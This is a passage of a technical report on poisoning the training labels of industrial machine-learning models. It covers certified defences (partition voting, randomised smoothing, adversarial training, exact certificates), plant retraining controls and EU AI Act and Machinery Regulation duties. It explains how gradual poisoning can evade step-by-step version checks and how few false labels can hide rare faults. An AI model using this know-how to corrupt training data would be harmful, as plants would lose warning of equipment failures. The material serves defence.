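Suppose that 101 models vote on a vibration reading, with 71 votes for "bearing fault" and 30 for "healthy". Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead by two. After 20 changes, "bearing fault" still wins by 51 to 50, and only the 21st reverses the result. Twenty wrong labels therefore cannot reverse it, however carefully the attacker chooses them. In general, the number of wrong labels that a prediction can withstand is

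(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote comes off the lead first.)

This number is a certificate for that one prediction. It proves that the vote would have been the same with correct labels, as long as at most 20 labels are wrong. The prediction can still be wrong, because models trained on correct labels also make mistakes.

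The division into parts must not depend on the labels, because changing a label could then move an example to a different part and affect two models. For label flipping, Levine and Feizi sort the examples by their measurements and assign them to the parts in turn. Every model can also learn general features from all the measurements, without labels, before it uses the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi tested this method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs.

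| Data (training examples) | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Wrong labels withstood by half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
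| Traffic signs (39,209) | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

A vote among many weak models can be accurate. With 3,000 parts, each digit model learned from only 20 labels, about two per digit, yet the vote was right almost 94 percent of the time. More parts allow larger certificates, because the number of wrong labels a prediction can withstand is at most half the number of models. But more parts also leave each model with fewer examples, which lowers accuracy.

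The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can also add or remove examples. For half the test photographs, it then held only up to nine such changes, and accuracy without an attack was 70 percent. Replacing one example with another counts as two changes. A compromised sensor falsifies the measurements themselves, so only this weaker guarantee applies to it.

Labels matter less when the classes are very distinct. On a set containing only the digits 1 and 7, a special version of the method was right on 95.5 percent of test pictures, and each of those predictions would have stayed correct even with 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels wrong. Presumably the two digits form such clear groups that labels are needed only to identify which group is which. A worn bearing with an unmistakable vibration pattern might be similar, but an early fault would not.

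*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. It also describes related methods such as bagging, which trains models on random, possibly overlapping selections of the data and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

### Adding random errors on purpose

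Randomised smoothing protects a prediction by adding random label errors. In principle, the software flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a model, and repeats this many times with new random flips. The final prediction is the one most of these models make. If nearly all of them agree despite the random errors, a few extra flips by an attacker cannot change the majority.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, derive how many flips are safe if a share p of the models agrees:

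r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

If the software flips 40 percent of the labels and 99 percent of the models still agree, the answer can withstand 19 flips. With 90 percent agreement, it can withstand six. If the software flips only 10 percent of the labels, even 99 percent agreement guarantees nothing. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same level of agreement, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. (A slower calculation roughly doubles the number of flips that the method can certify.)

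Training thousands of models would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then calculate a bound on the effect of the random flips without training the noisy models.

In a test with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could reverse over 99 percent of an ordinary model's predictions, each by flipping at most 23 labels. With smoothing, 81.3 percent of the test pictures were classified correctly and provably safe against 23 flips. When there was no attack, smoothing reduced accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from 99.1 to 94.5 percent. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, predictions for half the test pictures could withstand 175 wrong labels with smoothing and more than twice as many with partition voting.

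Flipping labels also causes problems when faults are rare. If the software flips 10 percent of the labels in the vibration data, about 98 healthy readings become "faulty" and 16 of the 18 true faults keep their label. Roughly six in seven "faulty" labels are then false. The threshold of the class-average model would fall from 5.0 to about 2.4 mm/s, which would cause many false alarms. Flipping fewer labels avoids this but weakens the guarantee.

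### Practising against label flips

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Researchers had mostly used it against altered measurements. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies it to labels with a method called FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine (SVM) in repeated rounds. In each round, FLORAL randomly picks a few of the training examples that most influence the decision boundary, flips their labels and adjusts the model to the altered data. Over many rounds, the boundary should depend less on any small set of labels. The procedure may also flip back labels that were wrong from the start.

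Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL consistently kept higher accuracy than other robust methods as the attacker's budget grew. FLORAL also did better than RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They tested FLORAL against the attacks by Xiao and Paudice and their colleagues as well as their own. They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a stable solution, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is safe.

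FLORAL could have trouble with rare faults because an SVM must give both classes the same total weight, so 18 faulty readings share as much weight as 982 healthy ones. The faulty readings will therefore tend to be among the most influential examples, and FLORAL will tend to flip their labels more often. A test on plant data would be needed to show whether the model still learns to recognize a cracked shaft.

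### Exact certificates for neural networks

The certificates from voting and smoothing are cautious, so a prediction may withstand many more wrong labels than they guarantee. An exact certificate gives the true limit. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculated the first exact certificates for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. A network with extremely wide layers behaves like a certain type of SVM, which let them turn the attacker's two-level problem into a single problem that standard optimization software can solve.

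They applied the method to neural networks that classify the members of a graph, such as people linked by friendship. In one small social network, a single wrong label could reduce a model's accuracy by 50 percent. They also calculated certificates for a whole set of predictions at once. These are more realistic than certificates for single predictions, which assume the attacker can choose different wrong labels for each prediction, because a real attacker has to choose one set before training. For most types of neural network, the damage levelled off over a middle range of attack budgets, meaning the number of labels the attacker can change.

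The calculation is practical only with a few hundred labelled examples. That is a severe limit for photographs, but the sterilizers had only 275 replacements in two years. A repair log might be small enough if engineers summarized each replacement as one example instead of 150 labelled cycles.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* makes the calculation much faster by restricting the model. It regularizes the SVM (penalizes the influence of single examples) so strongly that all training examples get equal weight. A prediction is then a sum of labels, each multiplied by how similar that training example is to the new reading. Suppose the sum is 9 in favour of "healthy", and the most similar healthy readings contribute 2, 2 and 1. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the sum falls from 9 to 5, 1 and then −1. Reversing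 the prediction takes three flips, so the certificate is exactly two flips.

This also improves partition voting, where we otherwise have to assume that one wrong label always changes a model's vote. Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3. An attacker must change three votes to reverse the result, so the ordinary certificate covers two wrong labels. If the calculation shows that each of the eight majority models would need five wrong labels to change its vote, the attacker needs 15, and the certificate covers 14.

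With this method, a few large parts can be better than many small ones. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, half of the correctly classified test pictures would stay correctly classified despite 219 wrong labels with 10 parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. On the digits, the figures were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 on the same photographs with 1,000 parts and a different kind of model, but this method can give a useful guarantee without hundreds of models.

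On some photographs, a single unpartitioned model could withstand up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2 percent of the training set. The strong regularization somewhat reduces accuracy, although the paper describes the results as competitive.

Regularization does not help against every attacker, and Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make a model easier to poison. Their attacker could choose the measurements of the false examples, while the exact certificates apply to an attacker who changes only labels.

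The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, it is an approximation that improves with width. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) criticizes this limitation and claims the first general method for exactly certifying standard, unmodified training. The method relies on the same family of optimization methods that limited Sabanayagam and colleagues to a few hundred examples, so it may also scale poorly to large data sets.

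Other methods calculate limits on how far altered data could move the model's parameters during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies this approach to poisoning, privacy and the removal of data from a trained model. According to the 2026 work on partition ensembles, such limits can become too wide to be useful within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

The newest of these studies, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), also covers attackers who change measurements as well as labels or who plant backdoors. In one of its tests on the digits 1 and 7, over 45 percent of predictions were correct and provably safe when 2 percent of the training data was poisoned. An earlier method could certify almost no predictions when more than 0.5 percent was poisoned. This is clear progress, though on one of the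 easiest tasks in machine learning.

### What rare faults and repeated readings do to the guarantees

Only del Moral and colleagues tested their method on industrial data, and their filter comes with no guarantee. The certified methods could miss every bearing fault in the vibration example, even without an attacker. If the software divides the 1,000 readings among 101 models, the 18 readings from faulty bearings reach at most 18 models. The other 83 models train only on healthy readings and always vote "healthy". The vote on a genuine bearing fault would then be at least 83 to 18 for "healthy", and the certificate would correctly guarantee that 32 wrong labels could not change that result.

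Splitting the data into fewer parts gives each model more to learn from but weakens the ordinary certificate. With three parts, each model learns from six faulty readings, but even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only one wrong label. The exact calculation might improve on this because it accounts for how many wrong labels it takes to change each model.

Time-ordered data causes a different problem, because one false line in the sterilizers' log can mislabel 75 "ALARM" cycles. If the software assigns these cycles separately to 101 models, that line can affect 75 of them, far more than the 20 that the 71-to-30 vote could withstand. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but its limit applies to the number of wrong labels, while the attacker is limited by the number of log entries they can falsify.

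The remedy is to keep all the data from one machine in the same part. The 67 sterilizers could be split into 11 groups of about six, with one model trained on each group. A false entry would then affect only one model. If all 11 models agreed on a prediction, false entries in up to five groups could not change the majority's prediction, however many there were. But with 34 replacements in the first half-year, each model would have only about three examples of a replacement to learn from.

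Some errors reach every part of the data, however the plant divides it. A gateway clock that is six hours slow shifts the labels of every machine connected to that gateway. If an old model labels the data for all the new ones, they learn its mistakes. Accidental errors can also exceed the limit of a guarantee before an attacker does anything. A certificate that holds for up to 1 percent wrong labels is no help if 5 percent of the repair entries are already wrong.

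Normal-only detectors have no written labels to flip, but voting could work similarly for them. Suppose an engineer trains seven detectors on SWaT's normal week, one for each day, and raises an alarm if at least four of them do. If somebody accidentally exports 46 minutes of attack data into the archive as one block, it affects one detector, or two if it runs past midnight, so at least five unaffected detectors can still raise the alarm.

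The drawback is that each detector learns from only one day, and one of those days includes the plant's start-up. The vote also does not protect against the same attack rows being scattered across the week, as in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, because each detector would then train on about 400 of them. It would not stop a compromised sensor that sends false readings every day either.

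## What should plant operators do, and what do the rules require?

Plant operators should treat every retraining as a change to the plant that somebody has to check, approve and be able to reverse. This takes several controls, because a signature that exposes an altered file won't catch a technician's honest mistake, and a new model can pass a general test while missing one rare fault. Most official texts on the subject are advice. The European Union has binding rules, but they take effect between January 2027 and August 2028 and cover only some industrial models.

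### Controls on the training data

Suppose a waterworks retrains its pump monitor on the first of each month, using readings from the data historian and labels from the maintenance system. The table shows one retraining cycle.

| Stage | Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label arrives | Record who or what produced it | Labels from a bad source, such as a stolen account, staying in the data after staff discover the problem | A wrong diagnosis by a trusted technician |
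| The data goes into storage | Sign it and keep every earlier version | Hidden changes to stored readings and labels | Data that was false on arrival |
| Somebody changes a label | Let only a few people relabel | Relabelling by a contractor or an intruder with an ordinary login | Misuse of a permitted account; new entries that are false from the start |
| Training is about to begin | Have a second person check rare fault labels | Typing errors and poorly founded diagnoses | Mistakes that both people take from the same log entry |
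| A new model is ready | Test it against the old one | General damage and missed faults of types in the test data | Faults absent from the test; backdoors |
| The new model goes on trial | Run it without authority beside the old one | Floods of false alarms; faults in the live data connection | Any fault that doesn't occur during the trial |
| The new model takes over | Keep an earlier model and its data | Long use of a bad model after its discovery | Harm before the discovery; poisoning older than the saved model |

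The record of each label's source should show whether a person or software assigned it. CISA recommends that an AI system log its decisions under its own identity, separate from any user or machine account. With such a record, an engineer could find and delete the 120 labels that the decision tree in the earlier example added to its own training data.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends storing data in a signed database to which users can only add entries. Whoever revises a label signs the revision, and the old value stays on record. The software also computes a short code for each data set, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one label. It verifies the database before every training run. If the check fails, the plant should stop the training and audit the database, but it can keep using the old model in the meantime.

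A limit on relabelling should apply to each class separately. A limit of 1 percent of all labels would have allowed the four changes in the vibration example, even though they affected more than a fifth of the recorded faults. If changing more than 5 percent of a class required approval, relabelling even one of the 18 faults would require it.

Checking the fault labels takes little time, because the sterilizers had only 34 replacements in half a year, or little more than one a week. However, a reviewer who checks only those labels will miss any fault that somebody has relabelled as healthy. Checking a random sample of healthy labels doesn't help much. With four false labels among 986, a sample of 50 has only a 19 percent chance of including any of them.

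It is better to review every label that has changed from "faulty" to "healthy", and every reading labelled "healthy" that the old model classifies as faulty. In the example, the old decision tree classifies 16 readings labelled "healthy" as faulty, including all four that were falsely labelled.

The reviewer also needs independent evidence, such as the removed bearing or its bench test. If two people each miss 20 percent of wrong labels and judge independently, both will miss 4 percent. If the reviewer only rereads the technician's log entry, the share missed by both may stay near 20 percent.

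### Approving a new model and going back to an old one

Engineers should run the old and new models on the same recent readings and check where their outputs differ. The original and poisoned trees classify 30 of the 1,000 readings differently, and all 30 change from "faulty" to "healthy". This pattern is a much clearer warning than the small fall in overall accuracy.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow poisoning. In the simple pump monitor example, an intruder raised the alarm limit by 0.01 mm/s an hour, or 0.24 mm/s a day. If engineers compared versions a day apart and rejected any whose limit had moved by more than 0.5 mm/s, every version would pass and the attack would succeed. If they also compared each version with the one they originally approved, they would reject the third day's version, whose limit would have moved by 0.72 mm/s. Genuine drift would fail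 the same test, so somebody would then have to measure the pump with a separate instrument to tell the two apart.

The NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This advice could mislead a plant, since the attacks by Kravchik and colleagues worked because they were gradual, though it may be a fair first guess about most intrusions.

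In the trial, the new model receives live data and logs its answers, while operators and controllers still rely on the old one. CISA recommends testing the model on separate equipment before the trial, starting with simple simulations and moving on to realistic hardware. A trial readily exposes errors such as a wrong unit or a gateway clock that is six hours slow, but it is unlikely to reveal that the model misses a rare fault. A fault with a 10 percent chance of occurring in a year has less than a 1 percent chance of occurring during a four-week trial. The only practical way to check for such misses is to replay recorded faults, if the plant has any.

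A plant can restore only the model versions it has kept. Suppose false labels enter the data on 10 March and staff discover them on 20 June. The labels may have affected the April, May and June models, so the plant needs the March one. A plant that keeps only the previous version can go back only to the May model. The engineers must also remove the false labels, or the July retraining will bring the error back. The March model may be out of date by then, so the plant may also need a way to run without AI, as CISA advises.

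A plant that buys its model from a supplier may not control most of these steps. CISA recommends contracts that require the supplier to explain its AI features and to report signs that those features can give improper advice. The operator should also be able to turn the features off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier.

### Limits outside the model

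If a model can control equipment, restricting its commands limits the damage even if everything it learned was false. For example, a poisoned model could send a command to heat a process from 70 to 95°C. If a separate controller accepts only targets between 60 and 80°C and lets the target rise by at most half a degree a minute, the model's commands can't push the temperature above 80°C, and operators have twenty minutes to notice the rise before it reaches that limit. A safety interlock, a separate device that shuts the process down at a dangerous value, gives further protection if the controller fails.

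Help Net Security reports similar recommendations from Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats. He would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the rate of change, flag anything outside the normal operating range and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

These limits work only if the poisoning can't affect them. If software recalculates the permitted range every month from recent operation, an attacker who slowly shifts the data will shift the limits as well. An interlock also needs its own sensor, because if it reads the same falsified tank level as the model, the tank can overflow without triggering it. A model can still do harm within the limits, for example by running equipment at 80°C for months and wearing out its seals.

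A missed warning is different because there is no command to block. When a poisoned monitor classifies a worn bearing as healthy, its output looks normal. A vibration switch that stops the pump at 9.0 mm/s might still prevent the pump from breaking apart, but the plant would lose the weeks of notice it installed the monitor to get. A plant might also have no fixed limit that responds to some faults, such as a crack in a part leaving the factory.

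Plants need checks that don't depend on the model to catch the faults it misses. Section 5's example put the yearly chance of damage from a poisoned model at 4 percent, assuming that other alarms and inspections missed the fault half the time. If the plant trusts the model and cuts inspections until these other checks miss the fault 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 7.2 percent. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information that the AI fails to detect. It recommends training operators to check the AI's output against other sensors and what they can see, hear or otherwise sense themselves.

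This danger is less prominent in CISA's worked example, which describes a fictional plant that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that the plant might replace equipment too early. The plant would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25 percent, maintenance costs fell by 15 percent and equipment effectiveness rose by 10 percent. A model that missed one rare, dangerous fault could meet all three targets for years.

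### Is ordinary industrial security enough?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". These standards divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted connections between them. All other connections are blocked by default, so an AI feature can't communicate outside its zone unless someone has allowed it to.

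Reynolds is right about the case he describes, an AI feature in control software that tries to contact an outside server. Zones also make poisoning harder. If office laptops have no permitted connection to the historian, an intruder on one of them can't rewrite last year's readings directly. The 62443 series also has requirements on user identity, access rights and system integrity, which support several of the controls in the table above.

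Many wrong labels arrive through connections that the plant has to allow. When a technician logs the wrong repair, an operator dismisses a true alarm, or a compromised sensor reports false values, a permitted person or device is sending a valid message along an approved route. Blocking that route would also block correct labels and readings.

In the same article, Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control and security products, says security staff should also look for unexpected changes, even from authenticated accounts, and compare them with firewall and network records to distinguish maintenance from an attack. Such checks could expose an account that relabels forty faults at three in the morning, but they would probably miss a single false "healthy" label entered during a normal shift.

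Ordinary security greatly reduces the number of people who can poison the data, but it can't show that a label is correct. A plant with excellent security can still train a model that misses a fault because someone made an honest mistake in labeling. It is reasonable to treat such mistakes as a matter of data quality rather than security.

Ejona Preçi, the security chief of the manufacturer Lindal Group, is more worried. In Help Net Security's *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking*, she warns that attackers could abuse the retraining process or hide early signs of equipment trouble by poisoning maintenance data. Her warning fits the laboratory evidence. Her claim that poisoning 0.001 percent of the data can be enough is less useful to a plant, because she names no study and the share is a thousandth of the lowest level in the SWaT contamination tests.

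### What the official advice covers

A plant can't rely on testing alone. According to NIST, poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as the F1 score, but poisoning aimed at a few cases is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. To target a whole group of similar cases, such as one type of bearing fault, an attacker needs false examples in proportion to the group's size, so a rare fault takes only a few. NIST also cites an impossibility result for defences against this type of attack. It recommends access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from, which make poisoning harder without ruling it out.

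The NSA guidance covers honest errors as well as attacks, and recommends validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Some of its advice suits large data sets better than a short repair log. For example, it recommends adding clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones, partly by creating small variations of existing examples. If a plant has records of two cracked shafts and one is labelled healthy, making 50 variations of each record would add 50 wrong labels and 50 right ones.

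CISA recommends sending data out of the plant network to the AI system instead of giving that system lasting access to the network. This prevents an intruder on the training server from using the connection to reach the PLCs, but false readings still reach the AI system along with the true ones.

None of these texts creates a legal duty. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance, and CISA says all actions under its document are voluntary. The 62443 standards are also voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. CISA also says current international AI standards are mostly designed for office systems, so even a willing operator has few written for plants.

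### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and changed how the law treats AI in machinery.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty-holder | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components; fixed limits on safety functions |
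| AI Act, Article 15, for listed uses such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | Provider of the AI system | Measures against data poisoning and harmful feedback loops |
| AI Act, Article 15, for safety components in other regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Provider of the AI system | The same |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer | Protection consistent with the AI Act |

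Article 15 of the AI Act covers both main problems in this report, data poisoning and feedback loops. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour, and where appropriate their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. A pump monitor that trains on every reading it has passed as normal seems to be a clear example of such a loop. Article 10 covers accidental label errors, because it requires training data to be as free of errors as possible.

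A plant operator that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. If the operator develops a high-risk model for its own use, it counts as the provider and takes on all of the provider's duties.

Many of the models discussed here will probably fall outside these rules. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A system used only to optimise performance or control quality, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. A camera that rejects pump housings for cosmetic scratches would be exempt, but one that checks pressure vessels for cracks might not be. A recital of the AI Act also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, which could exempt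 attack detectors like those tested on SWaT.

For machinery, the Omnibus moves the technical requirements for AI from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that the effect will depend on wording the European Commission has yet to adopt. The amending articles, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, allow manufacturers to rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards.

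The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A model that keeps learning from a machine's data appears to fit that description if it performs a safety function. An independent body must assess such components before they go on sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The law therefore requires limits outside the model for these machines.

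The regulation also requires that records of safety-related decisions be kept for one year and records of safety software versions for five years. These records could help an investigator find out when a detector began to miss a fault, but they need not include the training labels that caused the detector to miss it.

Two provisions of the Omnibus may weaken the protection against poisoning in practice. One treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. How closely anyone examines the training data will then depend on how assessors apply those conditions. The duty on feedback loops still applies because it is a robustness requirement.

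Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, and further units of the same model, can remain exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The Omnibus doesn't explain whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. For systems that do need an assessment, the AI Act lets providers describe planned learning in advance, and changes within that plan don't require a new assessment. An assessor may therefore approve a retraining procedure once without seeing the models it later produces.
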